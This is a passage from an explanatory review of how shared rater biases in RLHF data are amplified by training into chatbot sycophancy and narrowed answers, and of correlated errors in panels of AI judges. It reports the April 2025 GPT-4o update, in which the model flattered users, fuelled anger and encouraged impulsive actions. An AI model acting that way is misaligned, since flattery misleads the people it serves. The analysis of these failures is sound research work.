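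The last column is calculated from the paper's agreement rates, which range from 72% to 86%. These rates are less high than they look because a 2–1 vote counts as two-thirds agreement, which makes 67% the minimum. For length, a rate of 71.9% means that only 14 of 89 verdicts were unanimous, while three coin tosses give the same result a quarter of the time. The comparison isn't exact because raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Even so, the verdicts show little sign that the raters shared a view about which padded answers were acceptable.

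Preferences can look different in ordinary data, where these features occur together with others. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people preferred the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. They may have chosen some of the answers with jargon because those answers were more expert, not because of the jargon. That would explain why answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data but usually lost in the controlled experiment.

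A smaller study, *Judging the Judges* (2026), found a weaker preference for formatting. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair used headings, bullet points and bold type. They did not share the nearly unanimous preference for formatting that four of five AI judges showed. However, one of the two was the paper's first author, and 30 pairs are too few to outweigh the larger experiment. Headings and bold type may also appeal to people less than a simple list does.

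### Familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to believe statements that are easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that raters similarly favour familiar, predictable text. The paper measures familiarity with a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained on human preferences. If the model assigns a high probability to the words of an answer, the answer is typical of what people write. The paper then treats the score that raters give as a sum:

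score = true quality + α × log-likelihood + noise

The log-likelihood is the average log-probability that the base model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. The weight α measures how much raters reward typical text when quality stays the same, and is zero if typicality makes no difference.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. If that rating captures true quality, the quality terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

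difference in helpfulness = α × difference in log-likelihood + noise

α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, both far enough from zero that chance is a very unlikely explanation. The paper uses the Bradley-Terry model for its scores. Under that model, if two answers are equally good but the tokens of one are typically about 1.65 times as probable (a difference of 0.5 in average log-likelihood), the more familiar answer would win about 57% or 58% of the time.

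Matching pairs of answers on correctness rules out the explanation that typical answers win because raters consider them more accurate. But raters may still prefer typical answers for their clarity, which is a legitimate reason, rather than their familiarity. A correct answer can be rambling, badly organised or full of odd phrases. Raters should find such an answer less helpful, and a base model would probably assign it a lower probability too. To isolate the bias towards the familiar, researchers would need pairs that were equally clear and complete as well as equally correct.

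The correctness ratings may be biased, which could hide part of the effect. If fluent, familiar text seems more believable, raters might give a familiar answer with one factual mistake the same correctness rating as an unusual answer with none. The regression would treat the two as equally good, and if raters also found them equally helpful, it would show no bias, even though raters had overrated the familiar answer on both scales. The estimate could therefore be too high because the comparison omits clarity, or too low because raters misjudged correctness.

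The two estimates also don't show how evenly the preference is spread across raters, because α is an average over the whole dataset. The psychological explanation implies that most people should have the preference, but confirming this would require estimating α for individual raters. When people choose between equally good jokes or stories, preferring the familiar one may be a matter of taste rather than an error.

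### Working conditions and the interface

Raters may also make the same errors because of how their work is organised. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress can change what raters prefer. Someone who has spent hours reading about abuse or suicide might favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

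According to the paper, if a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall rate of choosing that answer rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the rate rises by 3 points. Adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't reduce this increase.

Correlation between raters makes this shift harder to measure but doesn't change it. In the paper's example, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

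These numbers are illustrations, and the researchers did not measure any raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who have to view violent or abusive material. No one knows whether people who compare chatbot answers experience similar strain, or whether it affects their choices. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing content. Testing it requires records of what each rater saw and when, which AI companies generally don't publish.

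Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would compare the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, to test whether their proposed measures of it are reliable. The pilot could not show how stress affects human raters, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training.

*Bias in the Loop* found some direct evidence that effort affects the labels. People had a weak tendency to save work by reporting too few errors in AI suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than the others, but they more often "corrected" suggestions that were already right. In a panel with mixed attitudes, some of these errors might cancel out, but everyone has the same incentive to save work.

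What a developer tells raters about a system can also affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which of its actions they preferred. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the driver may prefer the cliff road, but someone who doesn't will choose the safer one. The study concerned agents choosing actions, not chatbots answering questions. Still, if a briefing gives every rater the same mistaken idea of what a system can do, their preferences could all be wrong for the same reason.

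The interface may also influence many raters in the same way. compar:IA is a French government website where visitors enter a question, read two anonymous chatbots' answers side by side and vote for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that voters may regard a faster model as more fluent or reliable. They think differences in generation time could still affect people's attention, even though the site waits until both answers are ready and shows them together. Votes may also be influenced by a confident style, emojis, or a failure to read both answers.

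Termignon and colleagues list these as possibilities but did not measure any of them. They can learn little about who is affected because the site requires no account and does not collect voters' age, education or profession. Collecting more votes does not remove errors that voters share. If speed moved 2% of votes from slower models to faster ones, that shift would be about ten times the usual 95% margin of error for a simple percentage based on all 250,000 votes. The operators could test for an effect of speed by delaying answers at random and checking whether the delayed ones lost more often.

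### Do experts, or raters with time and tools, share fewer errors?

Training can remove some shared errors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of how well messages expressed empathy. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 qualities, and their agreement with the experts was usually low (median kappa 0.33). Because the crowdworkers' averages were higher on most qualities, recruiting more of them would not have brought those averages close to the experts' scores.

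Calling the difference an error assumes that the experts' standard is the right one. The experts had studied the theories behind the rating scales, so they could better judge whether a message met the written definitions. If a developer wants to know which messages would comfort an ordinary person, the crowdworkers' opinions may be more relevant.

More careful checking helps on factual questions. In the study of confident wording, the researchers found several times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. But the researchers were checking their own experiment, and they differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge, motivation and probably time, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered most.

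Experts can misjudge claims even in their own field. For *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in long research reports written by AI models. Each specialist had published in the relevant area, proposed the research questions, and chosen the three reports they felt most confident about. They also knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. They judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims with known answers correctly.

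That figure shows that specialists make many errors on difficult claims, but not that they make the same ones. Each worked on reports in their own specialty, and the researchers considered it impractical to find several qualified people for every claim. A panel of specialists would improve on any one specialist if their errors were mostly individual, but it would have the same problem as a panel of crowdworkers if the reports contained plausible mistakes that mislead most people in the field.

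There is also little evidence on whether specialists are less likely to follow an AI model's suggestions. Crowdworkers in a study by Schroeder and colleagues applied many more of GPT-4's labels when the interface highlighted them, but the study doesn't show whether specialists would be less influenced. The experts mentioned in the third section chose labels closer to a model's when they could see the model's labels, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove the effect.

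Search tools help only the raters who use them. The crowdworkers who judged the confident answers were free to look up facts but still missed most of the errors, while those who judged the misconceptions were not allowed to check. A fair test of the effect of time and tools would give similar raters the same answers and vary only those two things.

Such a test also needs reference answers that don't depend on the same kind of judgement. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters searched online to check whether sentences were accurate, and some raters had an AI assistant that searched for evidence and quoted it. The reference answers came from other human raters whose work was of high quality. This design can reveal errors that careful raters avoid, but if those raters had trusted the same misleading website as everyone else, their mistake would have counted as the right answer.

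## How does training on pooled preferences enlarge a shared bias?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose raters compare two replies to a user's mistaken belief, one that agrees with it and one that corrects it, and choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward model is trained only on the pooled choices, so it learns the same thing whether everyone leans slightly towards agreement or a few raters always choose the agreeing answer.

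The Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41 in favour of agreeing. Collecting more comparisons gives the developer a more precise estimate of the raters' bias but doesn't shrink the gap. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.81 with 100 comparisons, and from 0.37 to 0.45 with 10,000.

### From 60% of votes to 65.5% of answers

The next step trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the best possible result of this training:

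new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. For two kinds of answer, the formula multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β).

Suppose the chatbot initially agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and β is 0.2. The multiplier is e^(0.405/0.2) = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.59. This raises the odds to 1.90, so the chatbot now agrees 65.5% of the time, which is more than triple the initial rate and higher than the share of raters who wanted agreement.

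A smaller β allows stronger optimisation and makes the increase larger. Majority voting enlarges it further. If five randomly chosen raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the agreeing answer wins 68.3% of the labels instead of 60%, and the gap in scores grows from 0.41 to 0.77.

| β | Agreement after training on single votes | Agreement after training on majority-of-five labels |
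|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 65.5% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 99.8% |

With no penalty, a model that maximises the score will always give the answer most raters prefer, however small the majority. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, and the model always gives the first. A better reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it happens even when the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

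The same problem arises when developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO has an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the starting one. If DPO fits the 60% exactly, this reward has the same gap of 0.41, and the chatbot again ends up agreeing 65.5% of the time.

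The 20% in this example is the combined probability of all the agreeing answers the chatbot might write. But when Xiao and colleagues drew two individual answers to the same prompt at random, the starting model often gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, possibly because the answers differed in length. For such a pair, that difference can easily outweigh the raters' preference.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual KL penalty with one that rewards variety, so that the chatbot's answers match the raters' shares. In tests on two small language models, a practical version of this method reduced their measure of mismatch by 29% and 41%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also argues that the KL penalty gives majority opinions too much weight, and proposes separate controls for variety and for closeness to the starting model. Matching the raters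 makes sense for questions of taste, but on a factual question where 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a chatbot that matched them would be wrong 60% of the time. In the example, that is slightly better than ordinary training with β at 0.2, but much worse than with β at 1.

### When training raises agreement and when it lowers it

So far, every agreeing answer has had the same score. Real scores vary, because some agreeing answers are clumsy and some corrections are excellent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in general. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's score. Then

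change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(r/β) than the others. Both the covariance and the average are taken over the answers that the starting model would give. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) In the example, dividing the covariance of 1.055 by the average of 2.319 gives 0.455, which is the rise from 20% to 65.5%.

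Optimisation enlarges any tilt in the scores, including one towards the truth. If the covariance is negative, the same training reduces agreement. For example, if only 40% of raters had preferred the agreeing answer, the rate of agreement would have fallen from 20% to 3.2%.

The starting model's confidence also matters. If it agreed with the mistaken user only 1% of the time, training with the 60% preference and β at 0.2 would raise the rate to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. But stronger optimisation weakens that protection, and with β at 0.1 the rate would reach 37%.

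Weak optimisation shifts a chatbot towards whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. If the chatbot starts by agreeing 20% of the time, weak optimisation (β = 2) lowers the rate to 17%, but strong optimisation (β = 0.5) raises it to 58%. A developer who tested only β = 2 would think that training with this reward model reduces agreement. The reverse can also happen, where a few outstanding corrections cause strong optimisation to reduce agreement although weak optimisation increases it.

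### Which comparisons create the tilt

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores back to the raters. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. For each mixed pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. When P is 0.6 for every pair, B is 0.41, as before.

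B can be negative even when agreeing answers get most of the votes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing there would be dangerous. Agreeing answers still get 54% of all votes. But the tenth pair has log-odds of −4.6, which lowers B to −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. A developer can't predict the direction of training from the overall share of votes alone.

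Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted scores favour corrections by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough B guarantees a tilt towards agreement if the model fits reasonably well. For example, a B of 0.41 is enough if the true and predicted shares for mixed pairs all lie between 20% and 80% and the predictions are off by no more than about 6 percentage points on average.

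Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is certain to hold the user's belief. The Chatbot Arena results in the previous section fit this conjecture, but a proper test would have prompt writers and strangers rate the same answers.

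### Selecting the best of several answers

A reward model can amplify a bias without any further training of the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the agreement rate then changes by

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. The formula depends only on how the answers rank. A gap of 0.41 can therefore do as much harm as a gap of 10 if it puts every agreeing answer above every correction. In that extreme case, the user sees an agreeing answer whenever the chatbot writes at least one. With a 20% chance each time, that happens for 67% of prompts when N is 5 and 89% when N is 10. Usually the scores of the two kinds overlap, which makes the increase smaller.

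### How often do reward models favour agreement?

To find out how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from a sycophancy test that draws on general-knowledge benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

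The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for the three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot. For the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models generally scored the correction higher, so they had not learned to reward agreement in every case.

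The researchers then used best-of-N selection on answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, agreement with users rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the prompts where it had favoured correction. A pattern like this was likely because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, but the result does show that the tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. A version of the second chatbot trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the version it started from, although a single pair of models isn't enough to identify which part of the training was responsible.

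The figure of 30% to 40% is only a rough guide to how often reward models prefer a false answer. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone or length, and the researchers did not control for this. Some of the prompts also didn't contain a clear mistake. One was a question about the chatbot's favourite colour, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, while commercial developers often use much larger ones.

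The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as possible, and training that reaches the best possible result. Real reward models learn from limited data and can make errors that no rater made, as with the padded answers in the previous section. Training can then exploit those errors or stop before it reaches the predicted level. The formulas explain how a shared preference grows, but they don't predict the agreement rate of a particular chatbot.

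### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest λ that stops training from raising the agreement rate:

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. In the example, m₁ is 7.59 and m₀ is 1, so λ is 0.41. This penalty cancels the raters' bias exactly and leaves the agreement rate at 20%. Of the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one training would have produced without the penalty.

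The method leaves the chatbot's original mistakes in place, because it only prevents training from adding to them. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. Agreement can be subtle, for instance when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them, since they earn the reward for agreeing without the penalty.

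Shapira and colleagues did not test their minimal penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It remains unclear whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the chatbot's other abilities than a cruder one.

### How a liking for familiar text narrows the answers

A preference for familiar text grows in a slightly different way, because the starting model already favours such text. The previous section described how *Verbalized Sampling* models raters' scores as true quality plus α times the log-likelihood of the text. Substituting this score into the formula for the trained model gives

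new probability ∝ p × e^((quality + α ln p)/β)

where p is the starting probability. Since e^((α/β) ln p) is the same as p^(α/β), the two powers of p combine:

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

When several answers have the same quality, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results. Any positive α makes this exponent larger than 1, so probability shifts from rare answers to common ones.

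Training on pooled preferences can harm accuracy when raters can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a chatbot names Venus, Mercury or Mars as the planet closest to Earth on average, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training. The raters don't know the answer and don't look it up, so correctness doesn't affect their scores, but they slightly prefer whatever sounds familiar.

| Exponent | Venus | Mercury | Mars |
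|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference for familiar text) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 (α equal to β) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 (α three times β) | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With an exponent of 2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row. The chatbot becomes more consistent, but its most common answer is wrong. If raters recognised the right answer, the quality term would counteract the sharpening and could outweigh it.

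The previous section's estimates of α can't go directly into the exponent, because the researchers measured log-likelihood as an average per token, whereas p is the probability of the whole text. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.2 give an exponent of only about 1.03. The effect can still be considerable, because whole texts differ enormously in probability. If two equally good 100-token answers differ by 0.5 in average log-likelihood, training multiplies the odds in favour of the more familiar one by about 4.2.

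Chatbots often give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, the answer was California 95 times. When they asked for lists of states with probabilities attached, California came up 5 times in 100 and the answers covered 20 states, so the model could still produce other answers after training. But the example doesn't show that raters caused the repetition, since California probably appears more often than most states in ordinary text.

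Evidence from different stages of training points more directly to preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews findings that diversity survived supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then fell during DPO. For 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, repeated answers after training all had essentially the same meaning. The review also lists other causes, including the fixed templates chatbots use for conversations. Researchers also traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

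*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more preference labels would not remove the effect, because a perfectly estimated reward can still include the raters' preference for conventional text. But the narrowing is not inevitable. In the paper's experiments, some combinations of model and data produced answers that were more varied than the human answers they were meant to resemble.

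### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable was an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

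The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

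A made-up example shows how a weaker primary signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.2 higher than agreeing answers, while user feedback scores agreeing answers 0.41 higher. If 20% of answers agree at the start and β is 0.2, training on the primary signal alone lowers that share to 8%. If each signal gets half the weight, the combined score favours agreeing answers by 0.1 and the share rises to 29%, even if the user feedback is no more biased than before.

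OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that a new training mix made the model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that pooled user feedback was the main cause.

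The feedback also differed from that of the panels in earlier sections because users rated answers in their own conversations, and only those who chose to click a button were counted. These users had written the prompts themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. The company gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, as were most of the offline evaluations. But a flattering model will do well in such a test if users like flattery, so the good results could not rule out sycophancy. OpenAI did not require a specific test for sycophancy before release.

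Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because user signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the company's decisions for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. As with the annotator who checked the Mercury item, a few people noticed a fault that the pooled judgement did not reflect.

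OpenAI later trained directly against sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company as saying that it scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, much like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. OpenAI's system card for the model, *GPT-5*, reports significant progress in minimising sycophancy. OpenAI could take this approach only after it had identified the bias and found a way to measure it that didn't depend on whether users liked the answer.

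## Do AI judges add independent votes?

Developers increasingly use language models, known as AI judges, to rate answers because they can label items faster and more cheaply than people can. A single judge may have quirks, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, so some developers put the same question to several models from different companies and take the majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment called PoLL, in which panels of small, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets.

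A panel of AI judges can correct an error that people share only if most of the panel is right on the items that mislead most people. On the misleading items in the second section, each person is right 40% of the time. If nine models are each right on 70% of those items and their errors are independent, their majority is right on 90%. If all nine fail on the same items, the majority is right on 70%, which is no better than a single model. If the models have picked up human misconceptions from their training text and each is right on only 40%, the majority is right on just 27%, even with independent errors.

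### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured how independent the judges are on a panel of nine AI models. The models were from 2024 or 2025 and came from seven companies. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the most common human answer.

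The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset. Kohli repeated it on SNLI, which has the same task, and on AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A fourth test used RewardBench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, with one answer in each comparison marked correct.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation, ρ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
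| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Dawid-Skene weighting | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighting by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

On MNLI, five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and the other four add only 0.22. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide at most about 2.6 effective votes.

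To predict the accuracy of an independent panel, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed. Kohli then simulated a panel in which each model kept its actual error rate in each group but made errors independently of the other models. Allowing for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for models, so other kinds of difficulty may explain part of the rest. Either way, the majority vote is less accurate because the models fail on the same items.

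All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Independent errors would have produced an error rate of about 0.02%. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong, but they split between the two wrong labels. The judges shared a tendency to overuse "contradiction", which made up 51% of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset. Sending every item with a split vote to a reliable reviewer would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but the reviewer would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items.

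Choosing models from different companies did not make their votes independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93. The panel contained only two pairs from the same company, so the study is weak evidence on whether models from the same company are more alike. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

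Weighting the votes helped little, even when Kohli used the correct labels to estimate each judge's accuracy. Dawid-Skene weighting, which needs no correct labels, closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI and made the MNLI labels worse. A method that gives correlated judges less weight closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. If all nine judges choose the same wrong label, no positive weights can produce a different one. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that judge.

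### When the human majority counts as the truth

Kohli estimates that a human panel has between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to models. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators. The simulated panels also had one more member than the model panel.

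A bigger problem is that the study treated the annotators' majority answer as the truth. On an item with two options, at most half of the annotators can then be counted as wrong, so the study can't detect an error that most of them share. If 80 of the 100 had chosen Venus on the Mercury item from the first section, the study would have counted them as right and counted nine models that all correctly chose Mercury as making nine simultaneous errors.

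Mistakes in the reference labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose each judge is right on 90% of two-option items, the judges' errors are independent, and the reference label is wrong on 10% of items. A judge then disagrees with the reference on 10% of the correctly labelled items and 90% of the mislabelled ones, or 18% overall. Two judges both disagree with it on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 9% of items, compared with 3.2% if their disagreements were unrelated. The measured error correlation is 0.39, the same as on MNLI, although the judges' real errors are uncorrelated.

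This probably doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes. The correlation was also higher on RewardBench, where the correct answers did not come from the 100 annotators. But the annotators agreed that strongly on fewer than a fifth of the MNLI items. On many of the others, the models may have chosen a defensible reading that was slightly less popular.

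### Tasks with known answers

Some tasks have answers that can be checked without relying on a human vote. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items. The models checked claims against evidence, looked for errors in maths solutions and computer programs, and tried to tell true answers from common misconceptions. Half of the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 44% of the programs contained a change that made them fail an official test. Each model voted on every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes.

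Li and Hai treat each vote as depending on whether a hidden score passes a cut-off, and they estimate how strongly two judges' hidden scores correlate. For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These figures are on a different scale from Kohli's, which are correlations between errors. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a hidden-score correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.35, which is close to Kohli's results.

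If all judges have the same accuracy p and the same hidden correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel's majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.58, the result is 13.5%. A single judge is wrong 20% of the time, so even an infinite number of judges would remove only about a third of the errors.

Asking one model repeatedly helped even less. The median hidden correlation between repeated votes from the same model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced the average loss by only 0.001. After allowing for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family were more strongly correlated on bad items than models from different families.

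Correlation can also differ between good and bad answers, which affects what a unanimous vote means. As an extreme example, suppose nine judges each approve 80% of good answers independently, but all nine approve the same 20% of bad answers and reject the rest. They unanimously approve 0.8⁹, or 13%, of the good answers but 20% of the bad ones. If good and bad answers are equally common, a unanimously approved answer is more likely to be bad, whereas an answer with eight approvals is certain to be good. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations for good and bad answers were nearly equal, but they differed for some pairs of models.

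Developers can use measured error rates and correlations to decide how many judges must approve an answer. If accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more than a bare majority. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested their rules on the other half. Their measure of loss averaged 60.25 with majority voting, 52.50 when they set the threshold by how harmful each kind of error is but assumed that judges err independently, and 50.77 when they also accounted for correlation. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the harm of each kind of error. Estimating the correlations also requires items with known answers.

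### Checking a judge against the people it would replace

Developers often validate an AI judge by comparing its labels with a human majority. If the aim is to correct human errors, this check is circular because it rewards a judge for repeating them. For example, two judges might label the dataset from the second section, in which people are right 90% of the time on easy items and 40% on misleading ones. One judge is always right. The other always gives the answer most people favour, so it is wrong on every misleading item.

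| | Judge that is always right | Judge that follows the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen person | 80% | 84% |
| Agreement with a majority of five people | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Agreement with the majority of a very large panel | 80% | 100% |

The judge that follows the crowd does better than the judge that is always right on every measure except accuracy, and its advantage grows as the developer asks more people.

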